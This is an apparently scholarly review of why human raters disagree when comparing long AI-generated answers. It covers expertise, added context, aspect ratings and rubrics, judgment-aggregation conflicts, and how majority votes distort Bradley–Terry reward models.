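*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and their true internal judgment. Repeat ratings are a reasonable test for noise in this sense, but not for sincere mistakes. A rater who believes a false figure reports their true judgment both times, even though they would want to change their vote if they learned the truth.

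Abercrombie and colleagues proposed using repeat ratings to identify why raters disagree. They suggested that an item is probably subjective if raters disagree with one another but stick to their own earlier ratings, and ambiguous or difficult if they also contradict themselves. To test this, two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the labels had no significant relationship with the agreement figures. This may be only because the test was poor, since the two researchers often disagreed about the labels, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

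Another approach is to ask raters whether they stand by their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (2024) asked four raters to label how pairs of sentences were logically related, explain each label, and later review their own labels and explanations. It used 500 items chosen because earlier raters had disagreed on them. On 188 of these (38%), raters decided that labels they had given were mistakes. When they reviewed one another's work, they rejected labels on 258 items. They may have caught mistakes the original rater missed, or they may have rejected legitimate readings they did not share.

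## Whether expertise or a clearer question brings raters together

The researchers in *SciArena* mostly voted the same way when asked again, but a rater can repeat a vote because of a false belief, a guess about what the asker wanted, or a real preference. Changing what raters know can help separate these causes. If raters disagree because some of them lack knowledge, experts should disagree less than other people. If they disagree because they guess differently about what the asker wants, telling them what the asker wants should make them agree more. Any disagreement left among experts who know what the asker wants may come from different priorities, but it could also come from slips or unsettled preferences.

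Expertise won't always raise agreement, even when ignorance is the problem. Suppose the longer answer about sleep apnoea contains a plausible but false figure that ought to decide the choice. If no rater knows the figure is false and all of them pick the longer answer, they agree completely. If half of them know, two raters agree only half the time. If all of them know, they agree completely again. The votes improve as more raters know the figure is false, but agreement falls before it rises.

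### Experts compared with crowds

Ignorance affects some votes. *Style Over Substance* (2023) compared how crowdworkers and experts judged the accuracy of AI answers, using Elo scores, which turn wins and losses into a rating. Based on crowdworkers' votes, short, correct answers scored 963 and short answers with several major factual errors scored 955, which means the correct answer would win only about 51% of the time. Experts were good at finding the errors but missed some.

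*Chatbot Arena* (2024) measured agreement directly. On this website, members of the public ask a question and vote on answers from two unnamed models. Two experts judged two sets of these comparisons again:

| Set | User and first expert agreed | User and second expert agreed | Experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| Second | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The team says agreement with users was 5 to 10 points lower than agreement between experts, mostly because users made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. It attributes the experts' disagreements mainly to questions without a single right answer.

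The first set fits this account well. The experts disagreed with each other on about 10% of pairs and with users on about 25%. In the second set, expertise made almost no difference. The figures were 21% and 22%, and the second expert agreed more often with users than with the other expert. The users had also asked the questions themselves, so they knew what they wanted, while the experts had to guess. Some apparent user mistakes could therefore be wrong guesses by the experts.

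Other studies show that experts can disagree a lot. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), experts agreed on the better answer 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. MultiPref, one of the collections that Zhang and colleagues studied, had two crowdworkers and two experts judge each pair. The experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), but *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that they still disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. To tell whether expertise helped, we would need to compare this rate with how often the two crowdworkers disagreed about the same pairs.

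### Agreement among experts in different fields

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) hired three experts in each of seven fields. The experts were 22 to 32 years old and had an undergraduate or graduate degree in their field. For each of 698 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, experts compared a popular human answer with one by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The answers averaged about 100 words. Experts marked and explained errors in each answer and said which answer they preferred.

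The team measured agreement on about 15% of the questions. The last column below is an estimate based on the assumption that preferences on those questions split between GPT-4 and the human writers in the same proportions as they did overall.

| Field | Preferred GPT-4 | Alpha | Two experts agreed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 67% | 0.01 | 56% |
| Chemistry | 78% | 0.20 | 73% |
| Economics | 86% | 0.31 | 83% |
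| Biology | 75% | 0.36 | 76% |
| History | 91% | 0.52 | 92% |
| Technology | 84% | 0.53 | 87% |
| Law | 84% | 0.59 | 89% |

If the team spread its checks evenly, each alpha comes from only 13 to 17 questions, so small differences between fields mean little. Even the physics result may not replicate, since Xu and colleagues found a kappa of 0.50 for physics questions from Reddit. The study had no comparison group without a degree, so it can't show whether expertise reduced disagreement.

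Sachdeva and colleagues say the disagreement shows how hard it is to identify fine-grained errors, which then affects the overall preference. They insist that it is not a failure of their evaluation. Xu and colleagues made a similar point about their experts, but they explained the disagreement by differences in what experts value. Sachdeva and colleagues' explanation is much closer to the error view.

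Comparing the experts' marks could test this explanation. If missed errors cause the disagreement, experts who vote differently should have marked different errors. If they marked the same errors and still preferred different answers, they probably weighted those errors differently.

The study of query-specific rubrics has much more data, with 5,651 pairs of reports. Its overall kappa was 0.428 (95% confidence interval 0.412 to 0.444). Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, compared with 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. The team describes the first two topics as more verifiable and the last two as inherently subjective.

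That is a reasonable interpretation, but the differences are modest. If votes split evenly between the two reports, two experts would agree on about 75% of pairs in law, the most verifiable topic, and 67% in the arts. The 16 experts all had at least a master's degree, but the team rotated them across questions, so they must often have judged reports outside their own field, and specialists might have agreed more.

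### Why 71.4% agreement is not a ceiling for models

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their preferences. Rubrics from its best model matched the experts' preferred report on 65.7% of test pairs. The team concludes that the model closed most of the gap to that bound, and that its remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs rather than limited ability.

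The two percentages measure different things. The 71.4% compares one expert with another, while the 65.7% compares a model with the majority of a panel. How high a model could score depends on why the experts disagreed:

- **Some pairs are toss-ups.** Suppose all experts prefer the same report on 43% of pairs and choose at random on the other 57%. Two experts then agree 71.4% of the time. The best possible model matches the majority on all of the first group and half of the second, which is also 71.4%.
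- **Every pair has a better report.** Under the error view's formula, each expert picks it 83% of the time. A model that always picked it would match the majority of three on 92% of pairs.

The team's ceiling is correct only in the first case. If experts vote independently on each pair, the best possible model matches the majority at least as often as two experts match each other, so 71.4% is the lowest the ceiling could be. The model covered 73% of the distance from guessing (50%) to the ceiling in the first case, but only 37% in the second. In both cases, we would expect unanimous votes on 57% of pairs, close to the 57.8% the team reports, so we can't tell from the vote counts which case is right.

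The model also seems to have made mistakes on unambiguous pairs. If it did no better than chance where the experts split, it must have matched them on only about 77% of the pairs where they were unanimous. Some unanimous votes happen by chance, but even if 57% of pairs were toss-ups, a perfect model would have matched about 87% of the unanimous votes.

Models can also agree with individual raters more often than those raters agree with each other. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two raters who often labelled items at random. The raters had a kappa of 0.16 with each other, but a model trained on both raters' labels had an average kappa of 0.35 with each rater. This can happen because a good model always gives the more likely label, which a second rater sometimes fails to do. The simulated model did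 worse than the raters only when it lacked enough of the information they used. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems whose performance exceeded agreement between raters.

Language models have produced similar results without simulation. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of answers, but agreement between a person and a language model reached 90%.

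### What an underspecified question leaves open

An underspecified question leaves out who is asking, why, or what kind of answer would help them. "What is the best treatment for sleep apnoea?" could come from a patient, a doctor or a student. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a request ambiguous if it doesn't provide enough context to infer what the person means, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. Describing the asker may resolve the ambiguity, but if the instructions ask which answer is "better" without defining the word, raters can still interpret it differently.

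*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) contains over 20,000 examples in which the better answer is unclear until a context is given, and another context reverses the choice. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples to fit this pattern, so they don't show how often real questions do.

Evidence from real disagreements only suggests that a clearer question would bring raters together. Zhang and colleagues found underspecified tasks in about a fifth of disputed pairs, and physicians in HealthBench disagreed roughly twice as often when a conversation lacked information they needed. Neither study supplied the missing details to see whether agreement rose.

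*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) began with 3,580 questions from five collections used to test language models. GPT-4o classified 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective, 18% as incomplete and 2% as ambiguous, with some questions in several categories. An open-ended question can be clear, so the 76% overstates how many questions were unclear. Three language models each classified the same 1,881 questions (53%) as needing more context.

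For each of these queries, language models wrote follow-up questions with several possible answers. For example, "Is coffee good for you?" might lead to "Do you have hypertension?" GPT-4o then chose one answer to each follow-up question so that the answers together described a plausible person asking the query. People checked a sample of the follow-up questions and judged about 76% of them important.

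### An experiment with 2,700 ratings

Malaviya and colleagues tested three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the raters were given the follow-up questions and answers. In the second, only the raters were given them, before choosing between answers. In the third, both were. Participants from Prolific compared three pairs of models on 100 questions in each setting, with three raters per comparison, for 2,700 ratings in total. Raters could choose either answer or a tie. Five LLM judges per pair of models did the same task on all 1,881 questions.

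| Models compared | Judged by | Nobody sees context | Only raters or judges see it | Models see it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| | LLM judges | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| | LLM judges | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
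| | LLM judges | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

Context raised agreement by about 3 to 9 points among people and 3 to 11 points among LLM judges. All six gains among the judges were statistically significant. Among people, only one of the six was significant, the 8.7-point gain for Claude and Llama when the models also saw the context.

These percentages are not the usual measure of agreement. They give the share of votes that match the most common vote, so a 2–1 split counts as 67%. Three raters flipping coins between two answers would score 75% on average. The scores, together with the number of comparisons that had no majority, allow us to work out how people voted:

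| Votes on 300 comparisons | Nobody sees context | Only raters see it | Models see it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three raters agree | 77 | 93 | 107 |
| Two agree | 170 | 175 | 161 |
| All three differ | 53 | 32 | 32 |
| Agreement between two raters | 45% | 50% | 54% |

Chance would produce roughly 35% to 40% agreement, depending on how often raters called a tie, so raters without context were only a little above chance. The effect of context is clearer when we combine the three pairs of models. When only raters saw the context, their score on the study's own measure rose by 4.1 points. The standard error is about 1.7 if we treat the comparisons as independent, so the gain is unlikely to be luck.

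The cause of the gain is less certain. Raters who saw the context had to check each answer against every item in it before giving an overall preference, while raters without context had no such checklist. The checklist could have raised agreement by making people read more carefully, or by giving them all the same definition of a good answer. The LLM judges had a further instruction to choose the answer that incorporated more of the items. Showing some raters the context without a checklist would have helped to separate the two possible causes.

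The same problem affects another finding. Malaviya and colleagues report that context made people and LLM judges 5 to 7 points less likely to justify their choices by surface qualities such as style, and more likely to mention content. But they counted whether a response followed the context as content, and people who had just checked ten items about the context would naturally mention those items.

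The paper also reports much larger gains, of 9 to 15 points, on comparisons where one answer satisfied more of the items than the other. It labels these figures as human agreement, but the scores without context are identical to those of the LLM judges (68.03%, 64.00% and 73.22%). Either the label or the baseline must be wrong, so these gains are not reliable evidence about people. The comparison would be unfair anyway, because the scores without context cover all pairs, while the scores with context cover only pairs where the context gave raters a reason to choose.

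### Why the rankings changed

Context also changed which model won. Without it, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o on 40 questions and GPT-4o on 33, with nine ties and no majority on the rest. When both raters and models saw the context, GPT-4o won by 48 to 30. Similarly, Gemma 2 27B lost to Jamba 1.5 Large by 46 to 33 without context but won by 43 to 30 with it.

People's rankings didn't change when only the raters saw the context. Gemini still beat GPT-4o, by 47 to 38, and Jamba still beat Gemma, by 45 to 33. The rankings changed when the models wrote new answers using the context, probably because GPT-4o and Gemma adapted to it better. This change doesn't show that people judged the original answers differently once they knew who was asking. The original leads were also small enough to be due to chance.

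LLM judges were more sensitive to context than people were. Their preferred model changed in all three pairs when only the judges saw the context, although Claude and Llama had been almost tied without it. Using only LLM judges would therefore have overstated how much context changes people's verdicts.

### How much disagreement is left

The context and checklist together reduced disagreement between two people from 55% to 50% of comparisons, a relative reduction of about 11%. When the models saw the context too, the reduction was about 16%, but this includes the effect of different answers, which may have been easier to tell apart. The effect of context alone could be smaller than either figure, because some of the gain may come from the checklist.

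Real information about askers might help more than these invented descriptions did. Checkers judged about a quarter of the follow-up questions unimportant, and a list of ten preferences may still leave out the one that matters. Raters on Prolific may also have lacked the knowledge to judge which answer met a patient's needs, even if the patient had described them clearly.

Stating the asker's needs also makes rating harder. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), raters took another user's perspective to compare answers to coding requests. They called the task "difficult" and "exhaustive", and several said they sometimes skimmed especially long answers and relied on rules of thumb. The problem was worse for personalised requests, which were longer and often led to longer answers. More context could therefore spare raters from guessing about the asker but lead them to make new mistakes.

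People can be inconsistent even when they don't have to guess at someone else's needs. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own questions and repeated only 68% of their choices.

No comparable estimate exists for expertise. In *Chatbot Arena*, experts disagreed with each other 59% less than they did with users in one set, but only 4% less in the other. Hwang and colleagues found that the people who knew a topic best were often the most willing to call a difference subjective, which suggests that more knowledge won't settle every dispute.

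The experts in these studies had to infer what the asker wanted, while Malaviya and colleagues gave that information to raters who were not chosen for their expertise. In each case, the other remedy might have removed some of the remaining disagreement. A better test would have experts and non-experts judge the same pairs of answers, with and without a real asker's description of what they need. If the experts still disagreed after reading the description, and voted the same way again weeks later, different priorities would be a much more likely explanation.

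## Whether rating each quality separately resolves the disagreement

A rater who gives an overall preference has to work out what each answer gets right and wrong, and also decide how much each of those things matters. With aspect ratings, raters judge one quality at a time, such as factuality, completeness or concision, and whoever uses the ratings openly chooses how much weight each quality gets. The researcher and the doctor could then agree that the three-page answer about sleep apnoea is more complete and less concise than the half-page one, without having to agree on which is better. Xu and colleagues recommended this kind of evaluation after their experts disagreed.

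Aspect ratings also test the weighted-sum account, which predicts more agreement on single qualities than on overall preferences. The evidence is mixed.

### Agreement on single qualities

The prediction held in an early study, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). Paid workers marked three kinds of error in paragraph-length answers: irrelevant or repeated text, claims that the supplied sources did not support, and missing information. The same group also compared whole answers. They agreed more on each kind of error than on which answer was better, which the researchers attribute to more concrete definitions. The workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended.

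Physicians can also agree fairly well when they rate a single quality. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), they judged only whether AI answers were correct and agreed 84% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61.

The prediction failed in a much larger dataset. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 raters score AI replies from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and four other qualities. The table shows a weighted kappa, which penalizes a two-point gap four times as much as a one-point gap.

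| Quality | First ratings | After clearer guidelines and checks | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Raters agreed about as much on correctness as on helpfulness, and much less on the other qualities. The figure for coherence is low partly because most replies scored close to the maximum, and the formula gives lower agreement when scores vary little. This explains the low figure for verbosity less well, because those scores varied more.

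Raters may barely have distinguished correctness from helpfulness, because the two scores had a correlation of 0.94. The correctness score itself combined factuality with completeness, since the guidelines came mainly from an earlier collection, *HelpSteer* (2023), which defined a correct reply as one that makes no mistakes and covers everything the user asked for.

Agreement was lowest in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, by Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024). Doctors compared pairs of AI answers to questions from real patients and consumers, in four batches of 100 questions. Two doctors judged each batch. For each quality, they could choose either answer or rate the two equally good or equally bad. The table gives their agreement, with the agreement expected by chance in brackets.

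| Quality | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 45% (25%) | 36% (31%) | 37% (30%) | 49% (42%) |
| Helpfulness | 47% (27%) | 42% (33%) | 23% (19%) | 20% (19%) |
| Risk of harm | 51% (38%) | 50% (44%) | 77% (73%) | 81% (82%) |
| Reasoning | 40% (27%) | 36% (33%) | 17% (16%) | 27% (27%) |
| Efficiency | 32% (24%) | 37% (31%) | 26% (25%) | 11% (11%) |
| Bias | 92% (90%) | 95% (95%) | 95% (95%) | 95% (95%) |

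These figures imply an average kappa of about 0.14 for correctness, 0.12 for helpfulness and 0.05 for efficiency. Helpfulness is the closest to an overall preference, and agreement on correctness was only slightly higher, so rating the qualities separately barely improved agreement. The results may not carry over to longer answers, since the team told the models to write at most three sentences. The doctors also specialised in radiology and pathology, while the questions covered general consumer health.

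Aspect ratings can fail when one aspect combines two qualities, as the definition of efficiency does. An efficient answer leaves out nothing important and includes nothing unnecessary. The team had planned to ask about omissions and padding separately, but merged them on doctors' advice. A doctor comparing a thorough answer with a brief one therefore had to weigh completeness against concision, the choice that aspect ratings are meant to remove.

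The doctors preferred opposite answers in only 138 (11%) of their 1,239 disagreements. In 819 (66%), one doctor preferred an answer and the other called the two equally good. In the last batch, the agreement expected by chance on efficiency was 11%. It would have been at least 25% if both doctors had used the four options in the same proportions, so one must have used some options far more than the other did. Both findings suggest that the doctors may have seen the same differences between the answers but disagreed about how large a difference had to be before it counted.

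### Narrower questions

One response is to make each question more specific. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), a study of medical consultations, ratings on checklists written for each case were more reproducible than several broad ratings, such as how clearly the doctor or AI explained things. *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, found high agreement on rule-like qualities, such as correct use of honorifics, but less on concision. The team suggests that raters differ on how brief a spoken reply should be.

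*RubricsTree* (2026) replaced broad criteria for health advice with yes-or-no items, and its LLM judge's agreement with experts rose from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79. This increase doesn't show whether the experts agreed more with each other.

Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, asked experts about single claims. The study comes from Redpine, a company testing its own literature search service. Each question came with two to four claims that a good answer should make. Three biomedical experts with doctorates read AI answers and decided whether each answer stated, contradicted or did not address each claim. They did not have to decide whether the claim was true or how much it mattered.

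Even so, alpha was only 0.53 for whether an answer stated a claim. It varied widely by field:

| Field | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.75 |
| Cardiology | 0.52 |
| Neuroimmunology | 0.23 |
| Immunology | 0.20 |

The immunology figure comes from just 16 judgments of claims per expert, so it is very uncertain. All three experts labelled the same answers in all four fields, so they must sometimes have worked outside their speciality. Before collecting the labels, Dorm and Vesterbacka set a minimum alpha of 0.80 for testing their LLM judge. The experts' agreement fell below that minimum, so the team drew no conclusion about whether the judge was good enough.

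One of the study's questions, about frailty and strokes in certain heart patients, shows how experts can disagree about something this narrow. Two required claims are that the frailest patients have more strokes than the least frail, and that the risk rises step by step with frailty. An answer that says "frailer patients had more strokes" states the first claim, but experts could reasonably differ over whether it states the second.

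Borgohain and Mariathas found that which of HealthBench's 34 criteria physicians were judging explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Even a share this small can reflect sizeable differences between criteria, because much of the variation in any yes-or-no outcome is chance. With disagreement on about 23% of cases, a share of 3.9% means that disagreement rates have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points across criteria. Physicians would disagree 31% of the time on a criterion one standard deviation above the average, and 15% of the time on one equally far below it. Better criteria could therefore remove a fair amount of disagreement, though not all of it.

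### Shared judgment or obedience to a rule

*LFQA-E*, by Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024), reached a kappa of about 0.65 on long answers by restricting what raters could consider. It contains 7,323 comparisons between answers to exam questions in Chinese and Reddit questions in English. Each question has an expert-checked reference answer. Raters listed the key information in the reference, looked for it in both answers, and chose the answer that was more informative and complete by that standard, or declared a tie. Two people judged each comparison, which took about seven minutes. Before starting, each rater had to reach 90% consistency on 35 examples the team had already labelled.

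The result is impressive because the team deliberately paired answers of similar quality. But raters still gave one verdict per pair instead of scoring factuality and completeness separately, following instructions that set the priorities for them. Neither concision nor correct information missing from the reference counted. For a question about why swear words exist, the reference discusses religion, taboo and social class, so an answer about how swearing helps people bear pain would do badly, even if many readers found it more useful.

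A kappa of 0.65 therefore shows that trained people can apply this rule consistently. It doesn't show that they would have chosen the same answers by their own judgment, since the study had no untrained raters. Three more experts with doctorates followed the same instructions and scored between 73% and 80% against the released labels, depending on the language and measure. So new people can learn the rule, though they apply it imperfectly.

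Raters should sometimes follow a rule whatever they feel about the answer, as when they check a drug dose against the approved dose. Rules work less well for completeness, because what an answer needs to cover depends on the reader. Strict rules can produce excellent agreement and absurd categories, as in Kraus and Kroll's example of television violence. To check for this, the trained raters could also be asked which answer they personally prefer. If they often preferred the answer that the rule rejected, their agreement would come more from the rule than from shared judgment.

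Agreement rose in *HelpSteer2*, but this may be partly because Wang and colleagues removed ratings that disagreed. They clarified the guidelines, but they also added two raters when the first three disagreed strongly, and kept the three ratings that agreed most. Their supplier removed raters who often disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped replies whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. In all, they discarded about half of the ratings.

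Selection like this can create agreement by itself. If five people flip coins, at least three will match, so keeping the three most similar results gives perfect agreement by chance. The effect must have been smaller in *HelpSteer2*, which used a five-point scale and had only 3.41 raters per reply on average. Still, we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from clearer guidelines. Removing people who often disagree may also remove careful readers with unusual priorities.

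### The choice of weights returns in training

Instead of one reward model for overall quality, Wu and colleagues trained three, one for each kind of error. The relevance model scores each part of a sentence, the factuality model scores each sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. In simplified form, the language model's reward is

reward = w₁ × relevance + w₂ × factuality + w₃ × completeness − penalty

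The penalty grows as the model's writing drifts away from that of the original model, which helps to keep it fluent.

Separate scores show the model where it went wrong. In the team's example, an answer about boiling water begins with the false claim that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes and continues with the true claim that it boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets −0.5 for factuality and the second +0.5. A standard reward model would give the whole answer a single score, which would not identify the false sentence.

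But somebody must still choose w₁, w₂ and w₃. Wu and colleagues found that different weights produced models that behaved differently, and they present this as a way to serve users with different needs. The researcher and the doctor also disagree about how to weight these qualities. In the earlier example, the thorough answer won only if completeness had a weight above 0.45. A developer could see from aspect ratings exactly what the two answers offer, but would still have to decide whether to set that weight above or below 0.45.

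Wang and colleagues had to make the same choice. For part of their training, they combined the scores from their reward model as

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They chose these weights because they best separated good replies from bad ones on a standard test of reward models. Verbosity and complexity have no weight, so the doctor's preference for a short answer does not directly affect the score. The weights are at least visible, and anyone who objects can propose others. When raters give only an overall preference, the weights are unwritten and depend on who happened to rate the answers.

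The team also tried a method that does not combine the scores into a single total. They trained a language model to write replies with requested scores, such as 4 for correctness and 2 for verbosity. A doctor and a researcher could in principle request different levels of verbosity from the same model, but the team did not test this because they used only one set of values.

More recent systems replace a few general qualities with a rubric for each question. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that most of them still add up weighted checklist items, which a person or a language model must judge.

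*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* compared several kinds of rubric with its experts' overall preferences. The last column shows a research agent's score on *DeepResearch Bench* after training with each kind of rubric. Without such training, the agent scored 41.8.

| Rubric | Matched experts' preferred report | Agent's score after training |
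|---|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| A rubric for each question, written by GPT-5 | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| A rubric for each question, learned from experts' preferences | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The general rubric did no better than chance at predicting which report experts preferred. Its qualities may have been too broad to separate two good reports, or its weights may have been wrong for many questions. The learned rubrics did best, but their criteria and weights came from the experts' majority votes. Some of those votes were split over priorities, so the rubrics can make the majority's priorities explicit but can't show that those priorities are right. LLM judges produced the scores in the last column, so those scores do not establish that experts would prefer the new reports.

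### When majorities contradict each other

Rating each quality separately creates a further problem if raters disagree about the qualities themselves. Suppose three raters all accept an answer only if it is both factual and complete.

| | Factual? | Complete? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second rater | Yes | No | No |
| Third rater | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

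The majority judgments conflict even though each rater is consistent. Most of the three raters find the answer factual and most find it complete, so it should pass, yet most reject it. A team that collects aspect ratings would accept this answer, while a team that collects overall verdicts from the same people would reject it.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that, for questions linked in this way, no procedure that gives every rater an equal say and treats every question alike will always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgments. A team must therefore treat the questions differently. It can vote on the qualities and derive the verdict from them, or vote on the verdict and accept that the votes on the qualities may not explain it.

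The conflict isn't necessarily rare. If each rater independently calls 70% of answers factual and 70% complete, the two methods give different results for about 13% of answers. The conflict disappears if all raters agree about the qualities, but the medical and Redpine studies suggest that teams can't count on such agreement.

If each quality has a right answer, voting on the qualities separately has an advantage over voting on the overall verdict. Suppose three raters each judge every quality correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. An answer that is both factual and complete will pass 80% of the time if they vote on the qualities, but only 70% of the time if they vote on the verdict. However, an answer that lacks one of the two qualities will also pass slightly more often, 9% of the time rather than 7%. And if "complete" means something different to each rater, the majority vote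 on completeness may have no clear meaning.

Averaging scores avoids the conflict when all raters use the same weights, because averaging their weighted totals gives the same result as weighting their average scores. The conflict can return if raters use different weights, or if the team sets a pass mark for each quality and takes a majority vote on which answers passed.

### What separate ratings leave out and what they cost

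Rubrics can cover only the qualities their writers thought to list. *JudgmentBench*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), compares rubric scores with overall preferences on 30 realistic legal tasks. The team had a language model write excellent, good and intermediate answers to each task by varying its instructions on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored the three answers with a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better answer in each pair. The 51 lawyers gave about 1,500 judgments of each kind.

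| | Overall preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations overstate the gap for a single judgment. Each pair of quality levels has about 17 preferences, so even a modest tendency to choose the better answer usually produces the right order.

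One possible explanation is that experienced lawyers recognise good work in ways that are hard to put in a checklist. In about three quarters of the comparisons on a single rubric item, both answers got the same points. But the rubrics may have been a poor match for the six qualities that the team varied, in which case better rubrics would close some of the gap.

Length is another explanation. The better answers were usually longer, so the team rewrote the worse answers to reverse which one was longer, and asked lawyers to compare 300 pairs again. The team estimates that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. If all of this were bias, the advantage would shrink from 17 points to about 6, not far above the rubrics' 4. But longer legal answers may be better because they can cover more exceptions, so the effect of bias is probably smaller.

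Yang and colleagues also warn of halo effects, in which a rater's overall impression influences the rating of each quality. A lawyer who likes an answer might call it precise without checking the wording. *ExecRubrics* cites earlier work in which vague criteria encouraged halo effects. The correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness in *HelpSteer2* would fit a halo effect, but it could also mean that wrong replies are unhelpful. If halo effects are strong, the separate ratings mostly repeat the overall preference, and raters who disagree about the answer will also seem to disagree about every quality. Giving each rater only one quality to judge might help, though more people would have to read each answer.

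Rating each quality separately also usually takes longer. The lawyers spent about two and a half times as long scoring one answer with a rubric as comparing two answers. Wu and colleagues report that workers took about six minutes per question either to mark the errors in one answer or to compare four answers. Research reports already take a long time to read, so a few extra ratings would add proportionally less time, unless raters also have to check the reports' claims against their sources.

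## What is lost by aggregating labels and gained by modelling disagreement

Anyone who trains a reward model on overall preferences has to decide what to do with split votes. Teams usually keep only the majority's choice, then fit the Bradley–Terry model. This gives each answer a score, called its reward, and assumes that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = reward of A − reward of B

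If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 raises it to 73%, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Conversely, if a share p of the votes goes to A, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)).

### Three explanations for a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of raters choose the long answer about sleep apnoea (A) and 40% choose the short one (B). The gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. At least three different groups of raters could produce it:

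| Raters | Votes for A | Two raters agree | A rater repeats their own vote | Would choose "no preference" if they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A and picks it 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 52% | 0% |
| 60% always want A and 40% always want B | 60% | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% always want A and the rest have no preference, so they choose at random | 60% | 52% | 60% | 80% |

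A reward model trained on these votes learns the same gap of 0.41 in both cases, even though A is a mildly better answer for everyone in the first case, while 40% of people would be worse off with A every time in the second.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one forced choice from each anonymous rater shows how large the split is but not what causes it, however many raters there are.

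Adding a "no preference" option during data collection would identify the third group, and asking raters to repeat their ratings would identify the second. Subtracting the rate at which raters contradict themselves from the rate at which different raters disagree shows how much of the disagreement lasts. This difference is 48 points for the second group, 8 for the third and 0 for the first. In *SciArena*, it averaged 12 points.

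Doing this for each pair of answers would take many votes. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 single votes per pair, plus up to 64 repeated votes and 64 votes with a "no preference" option. Studies of long answers have far fewer ratings, so they could use repeats to estimate how much of the disagreement in a whole dataset persists, but not to identify the pairs where it does.

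Recording who cast each vote is cheaper than showing raters the same pair twice, and it can still reveal that one person repeatedly chooses the shorter answer. We can't see that pattern if raters have no names or ID numbers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) concludes that there is "no hope" of sorting anonymous people into groups when each may have given only one comparison.

### What votes leave out

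A majority vote also makes preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose a dataset has many pairs on which raters favor answer A over answer B by 60–40. A majority of three raters favors A on 65% of these pairs, so a reward model trained on the majority labels would learn a reward gap of 0.61 between A and B, instead of the 0.41 it would learn from individual votes. With nine raters, the gap would be 1.01. If A is the better answer and the votes for B are mistakes, this is an improvement. But if the raters have different priorities, adding more of them to each vote widens the gap even though 40% of raters still prefer B.

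Keeping every vote avoids this exaggeration, but votes still don't show how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. In the earlier example, the researcher scored A at 7.8 and B at 6.3, while the doctor scored them 5.4 and 7.9. If 60% of raters are like the researcher and the rest are like the doctor, A wins the vote. But B has the higher average score, 6.94 against 6.84, because the doctors prefer B by 2.5 points and the researchers prefer A by only 1.5.

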